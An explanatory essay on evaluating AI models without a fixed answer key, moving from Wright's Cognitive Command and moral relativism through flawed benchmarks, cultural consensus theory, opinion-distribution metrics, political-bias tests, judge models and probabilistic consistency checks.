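In the early 1990s Wright turned the difference between the tip and the sushi into a test of objectivity, which he called Cognitive Command. Wright (1994) explains in *Realism, Pure and Simple?* that a subject passes if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it, unless it comes from vagueness, involves a cognitive shortcoming such as bad evidence, faulty reasoning or an unreliable memory. He considers passing necessary for statements on the subject to represent the world in more than a minimal sense.

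Researchers can't run this test by counting disagreements. People disagree a great deal about what causes inflation and hardly at all about whether rotten fish tastes good, but the taste of rotten fish isn't a more objective matter than the causes of inflation.

Another philosopher, Timothy Williamson, objected that every subject passes. If one person calls rhubarb delicious and another calls it disgusting, they can't both be right, so at least one has fallen short. Wright replied that this step assumes that each opinion is definitely either true or untrue, which is what is in dispute. By similar reasoning, if two people disagreed about whether a shade on the border between red and purple is purple, one of them would have to be wrong, even though either answer is permissible.

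By 2021 Wright thought his approach left something out. An onlooker can decline to say that either person is wrong about sushi, but someone who calls it delicious has to regard the opposite opinion as false. His newer proposal is that "false" doesn't always imply a fault. Calling someone's total for the tip false means they made a mistake, whereas calling their opinion of sushi false only expresses disagreement.

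Even so, Wright lists four things that can count against a claim about taste. Someone's reactions may change from one occasion to the next for no clear reason, or hardly anyone else may share them. Something may have distorted them, as toothpaste distorts the taste of food. Or a moral consideration may override them. For example, when the comedian Tommy Cooper slid down the stage curtain during a trick, the audience laughed until they realized he was having a heart attack.

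These considerations give researchers something to check without an answer key, but they are hard to apply to a language model. People usually call sushi delicious because they have eaten it and liked it. A text-only model has never eaten anything and has to rely on what others have written about their reactions, so it has better grounds for writing that many people love sushi than that sushi is delicious.

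### Whether moral questions have answers

Wright doesn't try to settle whether ethical questions have objective answers or are matters of taste. He cites research in which ordinary people tend to treat morals as objective, and other studies that found a similar tendency even for taste.

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Slavery is one of their strongest examples. Most of us believe that a society in which everyone accepted slavery would be wrong about it, which is hard to explain if moral truth is only local custom. Defenders of slavery also had the kind of shortcomings that Wright's test requires, since they relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved and on self-serving reasoning.

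Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or a community. They can point to disputes that continue when both sides agree on the facts, such as whether to lie to a dying man about his son's death. Nobody has a way of settling such disputes that both sides accept. A realist can answer that nobody can settle what Cleopatra ate either. But we know what would help to settle that, such as a letter from her cook, and it is much less clear what could help to settle whether to lie to the dying man.

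Relativists also have trouble with the disagreements that make their view attractive. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, describes two unsatisfying outcomes. Some relativists give up the claim that members of different communities can disagree about morals. Others treat all such disagreements as faultless, which gives neither side a reason to reconsider. Yet meeting thoughtful people who reject one's moral views often seems like a reason to think again.

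This dispute affects how to interpret a test of a model's moral answers. If researchers score the answers against the majority view in a country, a relativist can accept the score as a measure of correctness by that country's standards, but a realist can treat the majority view only as evidence of what is right. For the realist, a model that disagrees with the majority might be right.

### Answer keys with mistakes in them

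Physics calculations have right answers, but the people who write the answer key can make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists and scored AI agents on whether they reached the specialists' answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to fail several. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answers were correct in all these cases. With access to the web, it solved 49 of the 50 problems.

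Two other problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers accepted every convention they had seen in the agents' answers. With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve. No other model solved it either. Its solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

Anyone with the training can redo the calculation to check whether the researchers changed the key just to suit the model, and it doesn't matter who noticed the discrepancy. A more serious limitation is that comparing the specialist's answers with the model's can't reveal a mistake they share.

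With a poem, it would be harder to tell a correction from a change of mind. If a critic reads a chatbot's praise of a poem and then raises its rating, the critic may have noticed a merit or may just have given in.

In programming, automatic tests often serve as the answer key. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source software projects, each reviewed by three experts before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. Another task's tests covered three bugs, though its description covered only one.

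The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate may be much lower among the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI had already picked out the tasks that a model often failed.

A model can pass a flawed test if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information from the software's release notes. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks too, according to the news site NeuronFeed.

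### Thermometers without a standard of temperature

The specialists could correct their key because they already had a method for checking calculations, but the first makers of thermometers had no established method for checking temperatures. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, course notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, describes how scientists developed one.

A thermometer scale needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. But checking that water always boils at the same temperature requires a thermometer. Early candidates for fixed points included melting butter, the temperature of the Paris Observatory's cellars and the greatest heat of summer. Even boiling water was less reliable than it seemed. In the 18th century, Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and found that the water then boiled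 at about 112°C.

The process started from sensations of hot and cold. Fluids expand when heated, so people could build thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is warmer than another but don't give a number. A thermoscope has to mostly agree with sensation, or nobody would have reason to trust it, but it can also correct sensation. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, while a thermoscope in it gives the same reading throughout. Thermoscopes then helped scientists find events steady enough to serve as fixed points, which they needed for numerical thermometers. Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration", in which each standard builds on the one before and can correct it in places.

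Numerical thermometers raised a new problem. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agree at 0 and 100 degrees, where their makers set them, but not in between. When mercury reads 50, alcohol reads 44 and water reads 26. One would already have to know the temperature to find out which liquid expands evenly with it.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. According to the NYU notes, mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees.

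Regnault's requirement can expose a bad type of instrument, but passing it doesn't prove a type is accurate. Thermometers with the same flaw would agree, and two types could both pass and still contradict each other. Agreement between different methods is better evidence. In 1837 Claude Pouillet used an electrical thermometer to measure the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C. According to the NYU notes, six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that.

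Moral philosophers do something similar when they test a general principle against firm judgments about particular cases and revise whichever seems weaker. But Regnault's method assumes that a thing has only one temperature at a time. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify this assumption, though we could hardly do without it. Relativists deny the corresponding assumption about morals. Two careful people might end up with different sets of principles, each internally consistent, like two types of thermometer that both pass Regnault's test.

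### Inferring the answers from agreement

Anthropologists often don't know the answers to the questions they ask. In one study, James Boster led Aguaruna people through gardens in Peru and asked them to name the variety of each manioc plant. He concluded that those who agreed more with the others knew more about manioc. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, turned this idea into cultural consensus theory, a mathematical method that estimates both the answers and how much each person knows.

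The method works because people who know an answer all give the same one, while people who guess agree only by chance. Let D be a person's competence, the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know, they pick one of L possible answers at random. Two people, i and j, then give the same answer with probability

DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

If M is the share of questions on which they match, we can remove the agreement due to chance:

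corrected agreement = (L × M − 1)/(L − 1) = Dᵢ × Dⱼ

For example, Ana, Ben and Carla answer 100 true-or-false questions, so L is 2. Ana and Ben match on 78, Ana and Carla on 74, and Ben and Carla on 71. The corrected agreements are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42:

Ana × Ben = 0.56

Ana × Carla = 0.48

Ben × Carla = 0.42

Multiplying the two equations that contain Ana and dividing by the other leaves only her competence, squared:

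Ana² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

Ana's competence is therefore 0.8, which makes Ben's 0.56/0.8 = 0.7 and Carla's 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. We calculated these values without knowing any of the correct answers.

The competences also determine how much each person's answer should count. With lucky guesses included, Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 85% and Carla 80%. Suppose Ana answers "true" and the other two answer "false". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, "false" is about 72% likely to be correct. If Ben and Carla had competences of only 0.2, Ana's answer would outweigh theirs, and "true" would be 80% likely.

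Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences estimated from agreement had a correlation of 0.93 with those calculated from the real answer key. The method also recovered the right answer to every question except one. Most of the students believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* had the last name Burton. (It was Kirk Douglas.)

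The method assumes that people's errors are independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another person more likely to make the same one. Suppose Ben and Carla used the same unreliable almanac. Their shared mistakes make them match on 80 questions instead of 71, while each one's agreement with Ana stays the same. Their corrected agreement with each other rises to 0.6, and the calculation now gives Ana 0.67, Ben 0.84 and Carla 0.72, which puts Ana last even though she knows the most. Language models learn from much of the same text, so agreement among them may be misleading in the same way.

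The method also assumes that the questions are equally difficult and that one set of answers is correct for everyone. Researchers can check the second assumption by seeing whether a single factor, competence, explains most of the pattern of agreement. For the students, the main factor was more than five times as large as the next. If a village had two groups with different customs, a second large factor would probably appear, and the method wouldn't apply. *Culture as Consensus* (1999), a later essay with the same title, questions whether anthropologists can find one true description of a culture among conflicting reports.

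Even when the method recovers a shared answer, whether that answer is correct depends on the subject. If nearly everyone in Japan agrees that upright chopsticks are rude, they are, because custom decides the matter. Agreement about *Spartacus* was only evidence of the right answer, and it was misleading. On a moral question, the method can recover what a community believes, but it would give a lower competence score to someone who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it. When a community is divided, there is no shared answer to recover, so researchers can only record how many people give each answer.

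## Comparing outputs with the range of human answers

Until recently, researchers who built datasets for language software usually threw that record away. To teach a program to recognize offensive comments, they had several people label each comment and kept only the majority label, known as the gold label. If three of five people found a comment offensive, researchers recorded it as offensive and treated the other two answers as noise from inattention or unclear instructions.

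Many researchers now want models to predict how human answers split. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) set out what a test of such predictions should measure. Besides error, they identify two causes of disagreement. A comment is ambiguous if readers lack information they need, for instance when it contains a slur that members of the insulted group also use for themselves and nothing shows who wrote it. A comment is polyphonic if everyone understands it but people judge it differently, as when they disagree about whether "I hate boomers" counts as hate speech. More context can resolve disagreement caused by ambiguity, but not disagreement caused by polyphony.

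Khurana and colleagues want a model to recognize when an input is open to different judgments, why it is, and what in the input divides people. They want the model to then predict the judgments, match how common each one is, include minority views, and present all this without overwhelming the user. In the 64 papers they surveyed, researchers mostly tested the predictions. Only one paper directly tested whether a model recognized why an input was open to interpretation, and none examined how to present the result to users.

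### How far apart two sets of answers are

A response distribution is the share of people who give each answer to a question. Researchers get a model's distribution by reading the probabilities it assigns to the answers, or by asking it many times and counting. For example, pollsters could ask a city's residents when to close the center to cars, and researchers could ask a model the same question.

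| Answer | Residents | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 60% | 85% | 0.25 |
| Only on weekends | 30% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Never | 10% | 5% | 0.05 |

The most common answer is the same, so a comparison of gold labels would show a perfect match. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

½ × (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.25

A quarter of the model's answers would have to change to match the residents' split, which is a distance of 0.25. A program with no information about the city that gave each of the three answers equally often would have a distance of about 0.27, only slightly worse than the model's. A model that always answered "every day" would agree with the majority every time but have a distance of 0.40.

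Total variation ignores the order of the answers. If every resident chose "every day", a model that always chose "only on weekends" would do as badly as one that always chose "never". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the answers have to move. In the example, 20% of the answers have to move one step and 5% have to move two, so the distance is 0.30 steps. The largest possible distance is two steps, so on the paper's scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the model scores 1 − 0.30/2 = 0.85.

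Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, instead measured how much better a model does than a program that gives every answer equally often:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / distance for equal shares)

On this scale the same model gets about 6 out of 100. Hu and colleagues divide by an average over each dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly. Both numbers are correct, but 0.85 sounds like success and 6 sounds like failure. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports a real case from computer security surveys, where models seemed to match people well by one measure of distance but most did much worse by another.

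### Polls for language models

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls into a test called OpinionQA. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. All 60 groups gave answers closer to those of the public as a whole than any model did.

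On a measure of how closely a model's answers match a group's, OpenAI's davinci, which had only been pre-trained, scored 0.77 with both very conservative and very liberal respondents. Its text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback, scored 0.66 with the very conservative and 0.71 with the very liberal. The newer model matched both groups less well, although people often describe the change as a shift to the left. It often gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, while liberals disagree among themselves. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only a little.

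Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

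Asking the model how someone from Russia would answer moved its answers closer to Russian opinion overall but sometimes produced caricatures. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, the same share as in the United States. The model's figure was 0.8% by default and 73.9% when it answered for a Russian. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring its answers closer to those of the languages' speakers.

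These models are long obsolete, but later studies have found some of the same problems. Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas and economic games, with participants from more than 130 countries. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100. Ten scored below zero, meaning they were less accurate than a program that gave every answer equally often. Models predicted stated attitudes better than choices, such as what to do in a moral dilemma. Their accuracy also fell when they predicted the answers of a specific group, most of all for groups defined by how religious they are.

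Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree and lowered them where people are most divided. According to Hu and colleagues, this happens because pre-training rewards a model for giving some probability to everything people write, while post-training pushes it toward one answer that raters like.

### Stating the shares or playing the people

Researchers can ask a model what percentage of Americans would give each answer, or have it play one American after another and count the answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies reached conflicting results partly because they mixed up these two tasks. The paper compares pre-trained models with post-trained versions of the same models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The table shows average total variation distances for the public and six groups,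 where lower is better.

| Model | Stating the shares | Playing participants |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, only pre-trained | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | not tested |
| Equal shares | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The post-trained Olmo model described public opinion fairly well, but when it simulated participants, it did far worse than giving every answer an equal share would have. It therefore had information about the range of opinion that its simulated participants didn't express. Post-trained models also exaggerated differences between groups to about twice their true size, whereas pre-trained models shrank them to about 70%. Pew collected the answers in 2019, and the models learned from text up to 2024 or 2025, so some of the errors may reflect changes in opinion since then.

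A model can match the overall split in answers and still get individuals wrong. If half of a town's residents favor a plan, a model can predict exactly half in favor but be wrong about every person. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, tested both the overall split and individual predictions. They gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans, and had the models predict each person's answers to two questions about vaccines.

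In the real survey, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. Gemini 3 Flash was about right on average but put 63% of people in one category. None of the models predicted the neutral answer for more than 5% of people. Claude's average error was 2.7 times as large for Republicans as for Democrats.

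A simple statistical formula using the same six facts came much closer to the real distribution than any of the models. Huang and Lee fitted the formula to answers from other people in the same survey, which gave it an advantage because the models never received those answers, but anyone who has such answers can use it. Changing the prompt had mixed effects. With a more formal prompt, Claude's predictions about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety agreed better with individual answers but fit the overall distribution worse.

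The narrowing also appears where nobody has a stake in the answer. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of 20 categories with human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Any single "oak" is a good answer, so researchers can see the problem only by comparing many answers.

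### Three ways to answer a divided public

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect a range of views. One is for the model to give each opinion as often as people in a chosen population hold it. This suits simulated surveys, but each user sees only one opinion, and the model repeats harmful opinions at the same rate as the population. Few users want a chatbot to favor a car-free city center on Monday and oppose it on Tuesday so that its answers match a poll. It also isn't obvious which population a chatbot with users all over the world should match.

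A model can instead give every reasonable view in a single answer. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. They count a view as reasonable if some evidence supports it, though not conclusively, or if a substantial part of the population would agree. If the range is too wide, the model creates a false balance between strong and weak positions. Alternatively, the model can answer from the perspective of a named group or school of thought, as a utilitarian or a Catholic bishop would. This is useful for someone who wants to understand or adopt that perspective, but it can produce stereotypes, as the answers about Russia showed.

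*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model's list of views can fail: low coverage and low validity. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity is the share of the model's views that people hold or find defensible. If residents hold five views about cars and a model lists six, four of which match, its coverage is 4/5 and its validity is 4/6. A model that listed every imaginable position would have full coverage but very low validity. Both measures depend on who decided which views belong on the list.

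In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues left much of that decision to 1,208 Americans. The participants wrote their own views on questions such as gun control, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well eight models' answers represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as covered if its average rating was at least 4 out of 5. On average, the models covered 35% to 41% of the views, and even their combined answers covered only 69%.

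On gun control, participants' votes showed six views. An answer that represents only two of them, one held by 61% of participants and the other by 5%, covers a third of the views but about two thirds of the people. The share of views matters more if the aim is to inform users about the range of opinion, and the share of people matters more if the aim is to make most users feel represented.

Such answers may also explain some of the lost variety. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, a 2024 study, found that post-trained models give less varied answers largely because they drop irrelevant material and combine several views in one longer answer. That can't explain "oak", since a one-word answer can't include alternatives. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models also covered fewer views during a conversation once users had revealed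 their beliefs.

### What companies count as neutral

AI companies test their models for political bias, and each test depends on a decision about what counts as unbiased. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that when Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it wanted the model to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and not favor some views over others.

*Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Neutrality here means staying objective however slanted the question is.

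Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) used pairs of requests to test neutrality, such as one for an argument in favor of the Democratic approach to health care and one for the Republican approach. A neutral model gives both sides equally good help, so a model fails if it writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few reluctant sentences for the other. Graders also checked whether answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

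These standards can conflict. A chatbot that refuses every political request treats both sides equally, which is why both tests also count refusals. A chatbot that writes excellent propaganda for either party would score well on equal help but badly on acknowledging the other side. Pairs built around two American parties also leave out anyone who agrees with neither. Equal treatment isn't always appropriate, either. If one side of a pair depends on a false claim about vaccines, a model would have to mislead readers in that essay to make both equally persuasive.

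Outside researchers have used other standards. *POW* (2025) examined which political positions models were willing and able to argue for. Most took left-leaning, liberal positions by default and would also argue for more extreme versions of them, but not for authoritarian positions or for ones that combine free markets with social liberalism. In another study, people compared pairs of answers and judged which way they leaned. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the models rated most neutral in these comparisons tended to cover fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, but they plausibly suggest that a bland, centrist answer avoids offending anyone and may represent very few people's views.

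### Answering like a writer of the past

No one can survey the Victorians, so a model's account of what they thought has to be compared with what they wrote. For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records and textbooks. They avoided famous works, which models might have memorized.

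Each question specifies whose answer the model should give, because people in 1876 disagreed as much as people do today. For example, one question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The model has to answer like Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist who wrote a history of the subject in 1922. Basu gave the credit to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote about education. A British government report of 1882 said that Macaulay's role was decisive, which is also an authentic answer but not the one Basu would give.

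The hardest questions have many acceptable answers, so Underwood and colleagues scored answers to them through head-to-head comparisons. A judge model compared pairs of passages, some genuine and some deliberately flawed, and a statistical method similar to the one used for chess ratings turned the wins into a scale. The judge then compared the tested model's answer with these passages to place it on the scale. For 80 questions, the researchers had more than one genuine answer, so they could treat one as if a model had written it. They set the scale so that such answers averaged 90 out of 100, which allows for ordinary variation among real writers.

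GPT-6 Astra scored 96 on knowledge and inference and 93 on filling gaps in historical texts. When models had to write new passages or dialogue, GPT-5.6 scored highest, at 71.7, with Astra just behind. The models' prose often suited the decade but exaggerated whatever seems old-fashioned now, with too many thees and thous and overly pious women. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong description of the writer, its score for new passages fell from 68 to 54, so the model uses the description.

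Of the open models tested this way, Talkie-1930, a small model trained only on old texts, gave the genuine answers the highest probabilities relative to the alternatives, but it scored only 33 when it had to write its own answers. A model can therefore estimate well how likely a historical statement is without being able to write a convincing one, much as post-trained models can describe a population that they can't act out. Even a perfect score would mean fitting the published record, which heavily overrepresents educated and prosperous people.

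### Advice that people rate above an ethicist's

In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Americans read advice from both on dilemmas from the column and rated GPT-4o's as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

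These ratings are good evidence that people like the advice, which matters if they are going to follow it. But they don't establish that the advice is correct, even though the questionnaire used that word. Appiah's column isn't a standard of correctness either, so the study can't show whether the readers recognized better advice or only preferred how it was written. High ratings are also roughly what one would expect for a model trained on raters' preferences, whether or not its advice is good.

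Some of the advice could also be checked against outcomes. If a chatbot tells someone to confess an old affair because it will save the marriage, evidence about what happened to similar couples is relevant. But if the advice is to confess because honesty matters more than the marriage, no follow-up study can show whether that is right.

### Models as judges

Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use models to grade other models' answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, a judge model sorted the free-text answers into survey categories. Its agreement with an expert was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the measured difference between simulated and real opinion may therefore come from how the judge sorted the answers.

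The usual way to validate a judge is to compare its judgments with people's. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how well a participant would feel represented by an answer, based on the participant's own statement and ratings of other answers. The resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.88 with the human ranking. A judge can rank models well while being wrong about many individual people, because some of its errors cancel out. The researchers recommend using the judge to narrow down a set of models before a study with people, not to replace the study.

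Researchers can test a judge directly on questions with known answers. Underwood and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge by giving it unlabeled pairs in which either both answers were correct or one was wrong. They used pass-or-fail grading only for questions on which the judge's average error rates were below 5%. For the harder questions, they checked the rankings against six human judges. A human reader would prefer the answer of a model with a ten-point lead about 55% of the time, so small differences in the scores mean little.

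*Chronologic* used only Claude models as judges, so it left Anthropic's models out of its results. Khurana and colleagues cite research showing that judge models can favor longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. Researchers can check for the effect of position by swapping the order of two answers, but the effect of style is harder to remove. Parikh cites a finding that judge models favor the most common outputs. This is especially a problem for tests of opinion, because such a judge would mark down an accurate account of a minority view for being unusual.

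To tell whether a model judges its own answers differently, we have to account for how strict each judge is in general. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behavior, includes scores from three judges for the same models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own answers 51.6%, about 7 points lower than the 58.5% Claude Opus 4.6 gave them. But Gemini's figures were also lower than Claude's for other companies' models with similar scores, by about 4 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 10 for Qwen3-8B, so the gap alone is not evidence that Gemini treats itself differently. The judges' agreement also varied with the behavior being judged. Claude and Gemini largely agreed about human pronouns (0.85), while GPT-5.4 and Gemini often disagreed about intentional human speech (0.24).

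Judges from different companies can also agree for bad reasons. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time. The models are more consistent, but their overlapping training texts may have given them the same view of what sounds neutral. The human graders may have had real grounds to disagree.

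### Whether matching opinion is being right

One objection to all these comparisons is that people can be wrong. In Huang and Lee's survey, 4% of Americans disagreed that vaccines are safe. A chatbot that told 4% of its users that vaccines are unsafe would match the population but misinform those users. A chatbot that matched public opinion in a society that accepted slavery would be worse.

Those who use such tests can reply that some questions are about what people think. If a campaign manager wants to know how many voters support a car-free center, the model has to predict the voters' answers correctly. The same goes for customs, such as table manners in Japan. A model that reports that most Russians oppose sex outside marriage has made a factual mistake, even if there is no fact about whether such sex is wrong.

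The reply works for statements about opinion. A poll can check whether most residents want the center closed to cars, though loaded wording and people who hide unpopular views can distort the result. Agreement from 60% of residents doesn't establish that the city should close it. Experiments that ask models to state the share of people who hold each view therefore test knowledge of what people think, and a low distance from the human answers is a real achievement. When a model plays participants, a low distance shows that it can stand in for a population, which is useful to a pollster but no reason to believe what the participants say.

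A match can still be weak evidence that the opinion is right if the people had good information and reached their views independently. Residents are more likely to meet these conditions when they judge how noisy their own street is than when they predict what a car ban will do to the city's economy. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe rather than a benchmark for a related reason. Developers benefit from learning that a model ignores the views of older people, but a model that matched public opinion perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices.

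## Checking outputs without an answer key

Some mistakes can be found without an answer key or a survey, because a model's answers can contradict one another. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. No team can win without surviving the group stage, so anyone can tell before the first match that at least one of the forecasts is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed a general method from such checks to test systems that outperform people, for which no person can supply the right answers.

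When questions are related, for example because one event is part of another, their true answers must obey a rule. A consistency check tests whether the model's answers obey it too. A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which.

### Bets that the model is certain to lose

Suppose a model gives Brazil a 60% chance of reaching the semifinals of the 2030 World Cup, gives Argentina 50%, and gives only 5% to both teams getting there. In 100 tournaments that matched the first two numbers, Brazil would reach the semifinals 60 times and Argentina 50 times. That makes 110 appearances in 100 tournaments, so both teams must be there in at least 10. For any two events A and B,

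P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1

If each of the model's probabilities is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, a bettor can turn the model's error into a certain profit. The bettor sells a ticket on Brazil for 60 cents and one on Argentina for 50 cents, and buys a ticket on both for 5 cents. That leaves the bettor $1.05 ahead before the tournament.

| In the semifinals | Bettor pays the model | Model pays the bettor | Model's total loss |
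|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams | $2 | $1 | $0.05 |
| Only Brazil | $1 | $0 | $0.05 |
| Only Argentina | $1 | $0 | $0.05 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $1.05 |

If the model had priced the last ticket at 10 cents, the bettor would only break even unless both teams went out early. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed profit a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can find one exactly when no assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes fits all the stated numbers.

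*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one bad case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other, though the first two add up to 78.33%. A bettor could guarantee about 1.1 cents per $1 ticket, compared with about 1.7 cents in the World Cup example.

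### How often models contradict themselves

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events years away. The table shows how often the answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, for instance by giving an event a 70% chance and its opposite 55%.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
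| Records and running totals move in one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are obsolete, but newer ones still pass the simple checks and fail those that combine several judgments. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple measures of consistency. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found that seven current models nearly always passed the simplest checks, then tested them on a harder one.

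In one of Potash's tasks, a model reads a source's report about a claim and the source's track record. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that the claim is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance that it is true if the source isn't. The chance that the claim is true must be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning didn't make models more consistent.

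Systems with superhuman skill can also contradict themselves. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns shouldn't change who is winning, but in 0.6% of such positions it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one position from a real game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then gave Black no chance after that move was played.

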